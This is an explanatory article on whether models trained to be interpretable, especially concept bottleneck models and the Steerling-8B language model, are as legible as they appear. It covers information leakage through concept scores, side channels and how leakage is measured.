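# Whether models trained to be interpretable are as legible as they look

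## What it means for legibility to be genuine

A neural network is a program made of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number in a list of inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The output, called the neuron's activation, changes with the input. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A procedure called an optimiser computes the network's error on a set of examples as a single number, the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody writes down what any neuron is for, and a person can learn almost nothing about how the network turns an input into an answer by reading the finished weights, which can number in the billions.

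Most interpretability research tries to explain a network after it has been trained. The alternative is to change the training so that the network comes out readable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, offers a usable criterion for telling the two apart. In an intrinsically interpretable model, the readable parts are part of the computation, so changing one of them changes the output. A chart drawn afterwards fails this criterion because redrawing it doesn't change the model's output. The hope is that when the readable parts are part of the computation, there is no gap between the explanation and what the model does.

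Researchers have tried to train interpretable models in five main ways. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that people have named in advance, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then compute the answer from those predictions. Disentanglement losses push a network to represent each factor behind its data, such as an object's position or size, with a separate number. Modularity penalties discourage connections between groups of neurons, so that each group might perform a separate function. Sparse activation functions let only a few neurons respond strongly to any one input, which favours neurons that stand for a single concept. Weight-sparse transformers keep nearly all their weights at exactly zero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

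All five are meant to increase legibility, which is how easily a person can form an explanation of what a model, or part of it, computes. But an explanation that is easy to form can still be wrong.

### The penalised loss

The usual way to train for legibility is to add a term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × interpretability penalty

The task loss counts the model's mistakes. The penalty grows as the network departs from a form the designer considers readable. The designer also chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy the optimiser will give up for a lower penalty. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) already applied this approach to simple linear models. It separates "soft" qualities, which go into the penalty and can be sacrificed for accuracy, from "hard" ones, which every admissible model must have.

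A computer has to calculate the penalty at every step of training, and it can't calculate whether a person would understand the model. Designers therefore use a measurable proxy, such as the number of nonzero weights, which can be far removed from the goal. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, wanted networks that a person could step through like a flowchart. As *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes the method, it fits a decision tree to the network's own predictions and penalises the average number of branching points between the top of the tree and an answer. That number has no gradient for the optimiser to use, so a second, small network learns to estimate it from the first one's weights. The optimiser is therefore lowering an estimate of the length of a tree that approximates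 the network. This still seems to have helped. Wu and colleagues report models that people can simulate more easily than those trained with simpler penalties, with no loss of predictive power.

An optimiser lowers the penalty in whatever way raises task loss the least, which may not be the way the designer intended. Suppose the designer wants few active neurons and penalises the sum of all activations in a layer. Silencing most of the neurons would lower the sum but would probably reduce accuracy. The optimiser could instead divide every weight leading into the layer by ten and multiply every weight leading out of it by ten. If the neurons simply zero out negative sums, the network's output stays exactly the same and the penalty falls by 90 per cent, but the network is no easier to read. The designer can prevent this by fixing the size of the outgoing weights, but other shortcuts are harder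 to foresee.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) accept that a penalty "only locally encourages" the property it measures, and recommend building the property into the architecture where possible. If the output is a function of the named concepts alone, then no input, however unusual, can make it depend on anything else. This is an advantage, but the architecture guarantees only the constraint as written. For a concept such as "round", their method takes pairs of objects that people have ranked and computes a direction that reproduces the ranking. It is still an open question whether the model's "round" agrees with a person's on pairs that nobody ranked.

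The economist Charles Goodhart noticed long ago that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Marilyn Strathern's familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains why stronger selection makes this worse. Any proxy differs from the true goal, and the discrepancy varies from model to model. When selection is weak, the models that score well are mostly good ones. As it gets stronger, the top scorers are increasingly models whose discrepancy happens to be large. How bad this gets depends on how common very large discrepancies are.

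*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) examines explanations that highlight the words behind a model's classification of a film review. A standard score for these explanations, comprehensiveness, is the model's confidence on the full review minus its confidence once the highlighted words are removed. The team added a detector that recognises reviews with words missing, and had the model report almost no confidence on those. The score rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one highlighting method, while the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews did not change. Randomly chosen highlights reached 0.65 with the same trick, whereas the best real method scored 0.38 without it. This shows that a high score can be achieved without a good explanation, but because the team rigged the score on purpose, it is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces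 such scores. It is still reason enough to take seriously Gao and colleagues' warning that sparsity, modularity and disentanglement, the proxies the field mostly relies on, do not reliably track what people can understand.

### Three conditions

A model is genuinely legible when a person's explanation of it is faithful to the model's computation, includes everything that matters for the explanation's purpose, and holds on inputs that nobody used to develop it.

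A bank trains a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. The model computes its prediction from three units labelled "income", "debts" and "years in job". A loan officer studies the model and concludes that it predicts repayment for applicants with steady jobs and high incomes relative to their debts.

Now suppose that the "income" unit also encodes postcode. Two applicants with the same salary, debts and job history get readings of 0.6 and 0.5 because one of them lives in a poorer district, and the gap is enough for a refusal. The officer's account wrongly implies that the model treats the two alike. The account is unfaithful, yet it may predict nearly every decision correctly, because income and postcode tend to go together. Faithfulness therefore has to cover what the model computes on the way to its outputs, as well as the outputs themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020),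 in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it should be a matter of degree, because hardly any explanation would pass an all-or-nothing standard. It also depends on which cases one checks. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes an account that fits naturally occurring data from one that still fits when someone intervenes on the system. The postcode effect is easy to miss among real applicants, but it shows up when someone changes the postcode on a form and leaves the salary the same.

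An account of a model can also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose the "income" unit responds only to income, but the engineers add a fourth, unlabelled unit to recover some accuracy, and it comes to respond to the applicant's age. Everything the officer believes about income is still true. The omission may be harmless when telling a customer how much a pay rise would help, but an auditor checking for age discrimination needs the information that is missing. Whether an account is complete enough depends on its purpose, so a claim of completeness means little unless that purpose is stated.

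The last failure is an account that doesn't hold for new inputs. Suppose the officer formed the account from salaried applicants, and the bank then starts lending to the self-employed, many of whom leave the salary box blank. On those forms the "income" unit follows the size of the loan requested, so the officer's account is wrong for these applicants. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes the same risk for explanations of real networks, which can work on one slice of a benchmark and fail elsewhere.

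An account can meet all three conditions and still be unreadable. A printout of every weight is faithful, complete and valid on all inputs, but no one can use it. Interpretability penalties push towards shorter accounts, which can leave out content. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a stronger sparsity penalty can make a model's features look cleaner while discarding information that a faithful account needs.

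Legibility can fall short by being partial or illusory, and the difference matters a good deal. Partial legibility gives an account that is true of part of the model, as when the officer understands the "income" unit but has not found the age unit. The remedy is to keep looking and, meanwhile, to say how much of the model the account covers. Illusory legibility gives a false account of the model, as when the officer mistakes a mixture of salary and postcode for salary, and further work based on that account builds on the error.

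Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how partial legibility becomes illusory. In their hypothetical example, a safety team examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and reports that it found no mechanism for deception. The report may be correct about that 30 per cent, but a reader would be wrong to assume it covers the rest. Careful researchers can make a similar mistake about their own results. Barez and colleagues recount the study of small networks trained on group operations, a branch of algebra. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023, and a second team called it incomplete and proposed another in 2024. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a framework that covered both.

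### Looking inside a transformer

Much of the evidence concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between positions in the text, and a block of ordinary neurons, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither module overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream:

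stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything earlier modules have added, so researchers can ask what each module contributed.

Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the next module uses it, however small its numbers were. This makes penalties harder to design, because a signal that training has only made faint can return to full strength one step later.

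Even a single neuron may be hard to describe simply. Under superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Two neurons can represent three features if each feature is a different combination of the two activations, like three equally spaced spokes on a wheel. The features interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable if they seldom occur together. Each neuron then helps represent more than one feature, which makes it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with more than enough neurons to give each feature its own.

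Researchers use ablation to find out what depends on a given neuron or connection. They replace an internal value with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and see how the output changes. With enough ablations they can identify a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections said to carry out one behaviour. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a circuit of 11 neurons that helps a language model predict the token "eat". When every neuron outside the circuit is set to zero, the model still gives "eat" 95 per cent of its usual probability. When the 11 neurons are set to zero and the rest are left intact, it gives "eat" 20 per cent of its usual probability. The circuit is nearly enough to produce the behaviour, but something outside it also contributes, so an explanation covering only the 11 neurons would be incomplete. Ablation also has a weakness, because it puts a network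 into states that it may never reach in normal use. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, a 2026 study of circuit evaluation, found that when two circuits were the same size, scores based on such replacements sometimes favoured the one that reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

The postcode in the "income" unit calls for another kind of measurement: how much does one quantity reveal about another? Mutual information answers in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. In symbols,

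I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X to begin with and H(X | Y) is what remains, on average, once Y is known. If applicants come equally from two districts, the uncertainty about the district is one bit. If the unit's reading lets an observer name the right district nine times out of ten, whichever district it is, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

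Some of the postcode information in the unit may come from income itself. If one district is richer than another, even an accurate income figure gives some information about address. Only information beyond the applicant's true income counts against the label, and researchers call this leakage. The number of bits also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. The later layers might ignore the postcode signal, and testing this requires changing the signal and checking whether the decision changes.

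## Concept bottleneck models and information that leaks through the concepts

The bank's loan model, with its units for income, debts and years in the job, is a small concept bottleneck model, or CBM. Researchers built early CBMs for recognising faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Interest returned when *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) showed that the loss of accuracy could be small and that people could correct a model's concepts while using it.

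### Two losses and three ways to train

A CBM has two parts. The encoder, g, takes an input x, such as a photograph, and gives each concept a score. The label predictor, f, receives only those scores and computes the answer:

input x → concept scores g(x) → label f(g(x))

Almost any network can become a CBM. The designer resizes one layer to have one neuron per concept and adds a concept loss, which measures how far each neuron is from the correct value for its concept. This is used alongside the label loss, which measures errors in the answer. Every training example therefore needs concept labels as well as the right answer.

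Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, the model graded the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists already score, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the other, it identified 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird labels were noisy, so the team took a majority vote within each species, labelling every crow as black-winged if most crows had that label.

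They compared three training regimes. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the true concepts, the label predictor learns to get from the true concepts to the answer, and the two meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's scores. In joint training both learn at once, and the optimiser minimises

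label loss + λ × concept loss

As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network. As λ grows, it approaches the sequential one.

On the knee task, all three training regimes did at least as well as an ordinary network. Their typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary network. On the bird task, the ordinary network got 17.5 per cent of species wrong, the joint model 20 per cent, and the independent and sequential models about 24 per cent. Joint training recovered more than half of the accuracy that the other two regimes lost. But it got 3.1 per cent of concepts wrong, only slightly better than their 3.4 per cent, so it is unclear what produced the rest of the gain in species accuracy.

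### What interventions promise

The main attraction of a CBM is that a person can intervene on it. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that one concept, and the label predictor recalculates the grade. The same intervention also produces explanations such as "without the bone spur, the model would have graded this knee as mild".

Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, they corrected related attributes together, since a person who identifies the wing colour can answer every wing-colour question at once. Accuracy also rose substantially, but only after several of these group corrections. These figures assume an expert who never misreads a concept.

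The bottleneck also helped when misleading cues changed. The team pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, and the CBMs misidentified 48 to 50 per cent. Many species share each concept, so the concepts had appeared against many backgrounds during training.

In the same experiments, the independent model benefited most from interventions, although it was slightly less accurate without them. When the team lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 in a joint knee model, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its answers slightly worse. This suggests that the label predictor was using information in the scores beyond the concepts themselves, since correcting the concepts should not otherwise have hurt it.

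The form of the scores explains this. A hard concept is a yes or no, and a soft concept is a graded number, usually taken to express confidence. Most CBMs use soft concepts. In the sequential and joint bird models, the label predictor received logits, which are raw scores that can take any value and have not yet been converted into probabilities. No logit corresponds exactly to "true", so Koh and colleagues intervened by setting a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its usual values if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. A joint model that passed on probabilities instead responded better to interventions, but its error without them was 22.4 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for the joint model that used logits.

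### An example with two coins

A made-up case shows how much a soft score can carry. Let the concept c and the label y be independent fair coins, so that knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The encoder can see both in the input, and it gives these scores:

| Concept | Label | Score | Score rounded at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | y = 1 | 0.9 | present |
| present | y = 0 | 0.8 | present |
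| absent | y = 1 | 0.2 | absent |
| absent | y = 0 | 0.1 | absent |

The concept predictions are 100 per cent accurate, but the label predictor can still determine y exactly from the score, because scores of 0.9 and 0.2 always mean y = 1. The true concept carries no information about the label, so the 1 bit that the score carries about it is all leakage.

If someone intervenes and replaces each score with the true concept value, 1 or 0, the label predictor can no longer use the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. The percentile method does no better. It sets the score to 0.9 when the concept is present and to 0.1 when it is absent, so the model predicts y = 1 in the first case and y = 0 in the second. A user would conclude that the concept determines the label, although the two are unrelated.

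The concept loss does little to prevent this. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the encoder gives to the correct answer. For a present concept, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and a score of 0.8 gives 0.223. Using both scores as a code raises the average concept loss by 0.059 compared with always using 0.9 for present and 0.1 for absent, but it can reduce the label loss from 0.693, the loss from guessing a fair coin flip, to almost zero. At λ = 1, the reduction in label loss is nearly twelve times the increase in concept loss. A code made of 0.99 and 0.98 would raise the concept loss even less.

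Independent training would prevent the label predictor from learning the code, because the predictor would be trained on the true concept, which does not contain it. But the model's accuracy would then be 50 per cent from the start.

### The first tests for leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in the knee X-rays by shrinking the bottleneck to one concept at a time. They compared the joint CBM with an oracle, a model that predicts the grade from the true value of the same concept. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the joint CBM's was 0.44 to 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. One concept cannot support predictions that good, so the CBM's score for that concept must have carried other information about the X-ray.

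Their sequential and independent models did roughly as well as the oracle when restricted to one concept. This suggested that leakage could be prevented by training the encoder without the task, so that training doesn't reward it for encoding extra information about the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that this was not enough to prevent leakage.

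Researchers removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the task was to say whether the digit was odd or even. The right answer to both concept questions was "no" for every image, so true concept labels could support only 50 per cent accuracy, no better than chance. The researchers trained the encoder on the concepts alone and then trained a label predictor on the encoder's concept scores. The predictor reached 69 per cent accuracy.

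Training did not reward the encoder for encoding parity, but its scores still varied from image to image. A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between yes and no, so it preserves some information about how the images are arranged. The "is a four" score closely followed the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone is enough to predict parity with 86 per cent accuracy. The label predictor used this information. Mahinpei and colleagues also defined meaningless concepts by cutting the space of images with random planes. As the number of these concepts grew, accuracy approached that of a model working directly from the pixels.

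A second possible remedy was to give the encoder spare units. If the named concepts leave out information the task needs, an unlabelled unit might encode it, so that the named units encode only their own concepts. The team tested this with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that was positive when at least two of them were. If only two concepts are known, the label is certain when they agree and a coin flip when they disagree. The best possible AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, is then 0.875, and a network given the two true concepts scored exactly that. A joint CBM with two units, one for each known concept, reached 0.999. Each unit also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a unit that encoded only its own concept would have scored 0.5.

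Adding a third, unlabelled unit did not fix this. The unit did not consistently learn the missing concept across training runs, and it sometimes encoded information about the two named concepts. The loss does not specify which information each unit should encode.

The third remedy was concept whitening, a 2020 method that makes a layer's outputs uncorrelated and lines up selected outputs with selected concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to the task of deciding whether a digit was below four, and picked a training run that passed the method's purity checks. A small network could still identify any of the three relevant digits from any single output with over 95 per cent accuracy. One reason was that the purity checks reduced each output to one number, while the later layers received a whole grid of values. The other was that two uncorrelated quantities can still predict each other,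 as when one is the square of the other and positive and negative values are equally common.

The leakage also made the explanation misleading. "Is a one" and "is a two" mattered equally for the task, but the final layer gave them weights of 0.874 and 0.056. Someone reading those weights would have concluded that "is a two" hardly affected the model's predictions.

Hard concepts prevent the kind of leakage seen in the two-coin code, and some later CBMs adopted them for that reason. They don't prevent all leakage either. In the experiment with random planes, the yes-or-no answers also became more useful for predicting parity as their number grew, because enough answers to arbitrary questions determine where an image lies.

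These were early demonstrations on small networks, and several used tasks built to make leakage easy to see. They showed that accurate concepts can leak information and that some obvious remedies fail, but they left the question of how much a typical CBM leaks to later work.

### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the image

Leakage concerns the information a concept's score passes on. A separate problem is which parts of the input the encoder used to produce that score. Margeloiu and colleagues examined this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird. The maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with every saliency method the team tried, in both independent and joint models. However, the team suggested that saliency methods may be ill suited to CBMs.

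In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test by altering the image. They blacked out the part of the bird that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score moved. Then they blacked out a part belonging to a different concept and measured the same score again. If the encoder uses the right part of the image, the first change should move the score a lot and the second should barely move it. The average shifts were 0.113 and 0.107. In one photograph, covering the tail did not change the predicted tail colour.

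The encoder was presumably inferring the tail from the head and body. The bird labels encourage this because the majority vote gives all members of a species the same attributes, so an encoder that recognises the species can predict the tail colour without using the tail itself. The prediction will usually be correct, but "the model saw a black tail" is then a false account of how the model reached its answer, and the prediction is likely to be wrong for a bird whose tail is unusual for its species.

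The problem was milder on photographs of everyday objects, where the shifts were 0.144 and 0.095. It can also appear when the data contain no shortcut. Raman and colleagues generated images in which the shapes at different positions were independent, trained encoders to perfect accuracy, and then searched for the changes outside a concept's region that would most alter its score. In the deepest networks, these worst-case changes could move the score across almost its whole range. Simply masking an irrelevant shape had a smaller effect, moving a seven-layer model's score by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.5 for masking the relevant one. Training on more varied combinations of concepts also reduced the dependence on irrelevant features.

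Three newer kinds of CBM had the same problem on the bird images. In each, the two masks had almost identical effects. One of the three was the label-free CBM, which takes its concept labels from another AI model. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models often attend to unrelated parts of an image.

### Whether there is a bottleneck at all

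The early papers treated leakage as a fault that better training might remove. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to encode its concept, but no term in the objective prevents the unit from encoding other information too. In principle, a unit could encode the entire input and still have a perfect concept loss.

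They measured this leakage by withholding some facts about each image from the list of concepts. One network then guessed a withheld fact from the true concepts alone, and another guessed it from the true concepts plus the CBM's internal scores. The second network's improvement over the first, as a share of the original uncertainty, measures how much extra information the scores carry about that fact.

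In one set of object images, the withheld fact was horizontal position. An ordinary network's representation reduced uncertainty about it by 35 per cent, and a CBM's by 28 per cent. In a second synthetic set, the figures were 45 and 18 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they were 20 and 19 per cent, and on the birds both were about 4 per cent. The title slightly overstates the case, because concept training removed more than half of the extra information in the second synthetic set, though much less in the others. Concept embedding models, which give each concept a list of numbers instead of one, sometimes retained more of this information than an ordinary network.

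Nearly all of the standard CBM's success on the first set of object images came from information that its concept labels do not mention. The task was to name the object's shape, and the concepts, such as colour and size, were of little help. The CBM was right 99.9 per cent of the time, while two variants that convert the concept scores to yes-or-no values before predicting the label were right 24.2 per cent of the time. The variants' internal scores held about as much extra information as the CBM's, but the label predictor could not use it.

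This case was deliberately hard because the concepts matched the task so poorly. On a set of animal photographs, where the withheld attributes were mostly predictable from the given ones, little information leaked and all the models responded about equally well to interventions. Where more information leaked, correcting several concepts in a standard CBM sometimes increased its error. Almudévar and colleagues propose a penalty on the extra information, one of several remedies researchers have suggested since 2025.

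### Concept labels from foundation models

All of these experiments needed concept labels, which few datasets have. Many recent CBMs therefore get their labels from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can judge whether a picture matches a phrase such as "black wing". Debole, Barbiero and colleagues compared such labels with human ones in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2026).

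The quality of the labels varied widely between datasets. On the birds, 97 per cent of the attributes the best labeller reported were correct, and it found 90 per cent of those present. On portraits of celebrities, both figures were below 70 per cent for every labeller. On simple computer-generated shapes, the best labeller reached only about 30 per cent, perhaps because the images were too unlike the photographs these models had learned from. The labellers were fairly small, and Debole and colleagues left out larger ones because of the computing power they need, so today's best models may well do better.

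More troublingly, they also found that models with poor concepts often gave good answers. On the generated shapes, a label-free CBM scored 0.96 out of 1 for its answers but 0.31 for its concepts, whereas a CBM with human labels scored 0.99 for both. On the portraits, where the task was to predict gender from attributes such as hair colour and glasses, the label-free model scored higher than the human-labelled one for its answers (0.99 against 0.95) but much lower for its concepts (0.41 against 0.75). A developer who checked only the answers would have chosen the label-free model, even though its explanations were less accurate. Even the human-labelled CBMs leaked on all three datasets, by the team's leakage score.

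A language model often writes the list of concepts as well. The published lists for the bird photographs include "A Mohs hardness of 10" and "A loud, harsh cry", neither of which can be seen in a photograph. These lists have from 370 to over 2,000 entries, while the human list has 112. When Debole and colleagues restricted the models to the human list, their accuracy fell below the published figures. Part of the original accuracy may therefore have come from the number of concepts rather than their meaning, as it did with the random planes.

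### Side channels

Some designers accept that the named concepts will never be enough and add a side channel, a second path from the input to the label predictor that bypasses the concepts. This is more transparent than leakage because the extra information has its own path in the design. Koh and colleagues suggested the idea in 2020 and pointed out its main drawback, that a person who corrects a concept cannot be sure the side channel isn't carrying an uncorrected version of it.

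Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel. They run the model normally, then again with the side channel's output replaced by something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average behaviour over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two answers agree. A score of 100 per cent means switching off the side channel never changes an answer, though it may still change the model's confidence.

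They found that leading models of this kind, when trained only for accuracy, depended heavily on their side channels. Penalising disagreement between the two runs reduced that dependence. Incomplete concepts can cause this dependence, but so can an overly simple label predictor. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the label completely, but a predictor that only adds up weighted scores cannot express the rule, so the model has to get the answer through the side channel. Making the label predictor simpler, and so easier to read, can therefore move more of the computation into the side channel, where it is hidden.

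Other designs limit the side channel in training. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model whose entire side channel is randomly switched off during training, which encourages the model to rely on the concepts. The model can also run without the channel afterwards. Intervening to correct a concept still leaves the side channel unchanged. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) address this by learning how the side channel varies with the concepts, so that correcting a concept also updates the side channel.

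The same issue arises in language models, where no list of concepts could cover everything a text might need. In August 2026, Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was trained with a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, which an automated system had used to label over a trillion tokens of text. On benchmarks, it came within about 10 per cent of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

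Just before its final layer, Steerling-8B splits its internal vector into three parts. One is a weighted sum of named concepts, one is a weighted sum of a much larger set of unnamed concepts that the model found for itself, and the last is whatever remains. The final layer is linear, so the logit of every possible token splits the same way:

logit = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The three parts always add up exactly to the original vector, so we can calculate how much each concept added to each token's logit. But this means the split by itself withholds no information from the final layer. Training has to push the model to use the concepts, partly by dropping the residual at random. The split also explains only the last step, not how the earlier layers produced the vector.

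How much of a prediction, then, bypasses the named concepts? Madsen and colleagues define a measure called concept contribution:

(|named| + |unnamed|) ÷ (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

They report that concept contribution improves as models use more computing power. But the measure includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much the named ones explain. If the named concepts add 1 to a token's logit, the unnamed ones 8 and the residual 1, concept contribution is 90 per cent, though the named concepts account for 10 per cent. The measure also ignores signs. If the named concepts add 5, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the whole logit comes from the residual, yet concept contribution is 91 per cent. A user who wants to know how far the labels explain a given token needs the three terms separately, and the model's design makes them easy to compute.

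Even a large named share would not show that Steerling-8B is as legible as it looks, because its named concepts are soft and can leak information like any others. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this. Early in training, they always replace the model's own concept activations with the true labels, so that the final layer learns what the labels mean. They then do this less often, and whenever the model uses its own activations, the language-modelling loss can again reward it for encoding more information in them than the concept names imply.

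## Measuring leakage, and the dispute over whether it does harm

Someone who has trained a CBM for real use needs to know how much it leaks. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to measure this. The methods don't all measure the same thing, and researchers now disagree about whether a leaky model is necessarily worse.

### Two kinds of leak

A concept's score can carry extra information about the label or about another concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the two separately. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the model's score for it, and Y for the label. In outline, the measures are

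concepts-task leakage = average over concepts of [ I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y) ]

interconcept leakage = average over pairs of concepts of [ I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) ]

In the two-coin example, the score carried 1 bit about the label and the true concept carried none, so the concepts-task leakage is 1 bit. The subtraction matters more for real data. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so even accurate scores for the two will be related. If an encoder infers the tail from the wings, the scores will be more closely related than the true attributes are, and only that excess counts as leakage.

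Parisini and colleagues report that both measures strongly predict how a model behaves when people correct its concepts, and do so better than earlier measures. They also found that concept embedding models, which let information about the task through by design, also leak information between concepts.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study, applied the two measures to four designs, with one training run each:

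| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so nothing in training pushes extra information into the concept scores. Explaining the model's answers by its concepts would therefore be wrong. A low leakage score is a good sign only if the model predicts the label from its concepts.

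The subtraction can also hide a leak. Suppose the bank sorts applicants into four grades, according to whether their income is high or low and which of two districts they live in, and that both facts are fair coin flips. The unit labelled "income" ignores income and encodes the district. True income carries 1 bit about the grade, and so does the unit's score. The concepts-task leakage is zero, although everything the unit passes on concerns the wrong fact. In general,

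I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y) = I(Ĉ; Y | C) − I(C; Y | Ĉ)

Here I(Ĉ; Y | C) is the information about Y that the concept score adds when the true concept is already known, and I(C; Y | Ĉ) is the information the true concept would add when only the score is known. A badly predicted concept can lose as much information as it leaks. In this example the "income" unit would be right only half the time, which would reveal the problem, so it helps to read the leakage score alongside the concept accuracy.

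### Why the estimates are uncertain

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure the added information directly, taking all the concepts together:

leakage = I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

This measure detects both the district signal in the bank's model and information that appears only when several scores are combined. But it misses interconcept leakage, because a wing score that reveals the beak shape adds no information when all the true concepts are already known.

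Nobody can calculate these entropies exactly for a real model, so the team compares two classifiers, much as Almudévar and colleagues did, except that here both predict the label. The first uses only the true concepts, while the second also uses the model's scores. Each classifier's average log loss on new examples estimates the remaining uncertainty.

A classifier that has learned imperfectly overstates the uncertainty, and the two classifiers can be wrong by different amounts. If the correct values are 1.0 and 0.8 bits, the leakage is 0.2 bits. Estimates of 1.02 and 1.05 would put the leakage at −0.03 bits, which is impossible for a quantity of information. Estimates of 1.10 and 0.82 would put it at 0.28 bits.

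Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data in which they controlled how much of the input determined the true concepts and how much was left over to leak. They tried 30 levels of leakage, datasets of 500 to 10,000 examples, and three types of classifier. The estimates mostly fell as leakage fell. Estimates from XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, followed the change most reliably, while those from a small neural network showed clear trends mainly when the data had little noise. A few estimates were negative, all in the smallest setting.

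Estimates were also generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. The trend within one experiment is therefore more informative than any single figure, and comparing leakage across papers is risky if they used different classifiers or concept lists of different lengths.

### Concepts that mean nothing

A cruder test, which doesn't require estimating entropy, is to give the model concepts that should be useless and check whether it still performs well, as Mahinpei and colleagues did with random planes. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tried this on the newer CBMs that take their concepts from foundation models. They replaced the concept list with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and separately with terms from Roman law. The models still got over 85 per cent right on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

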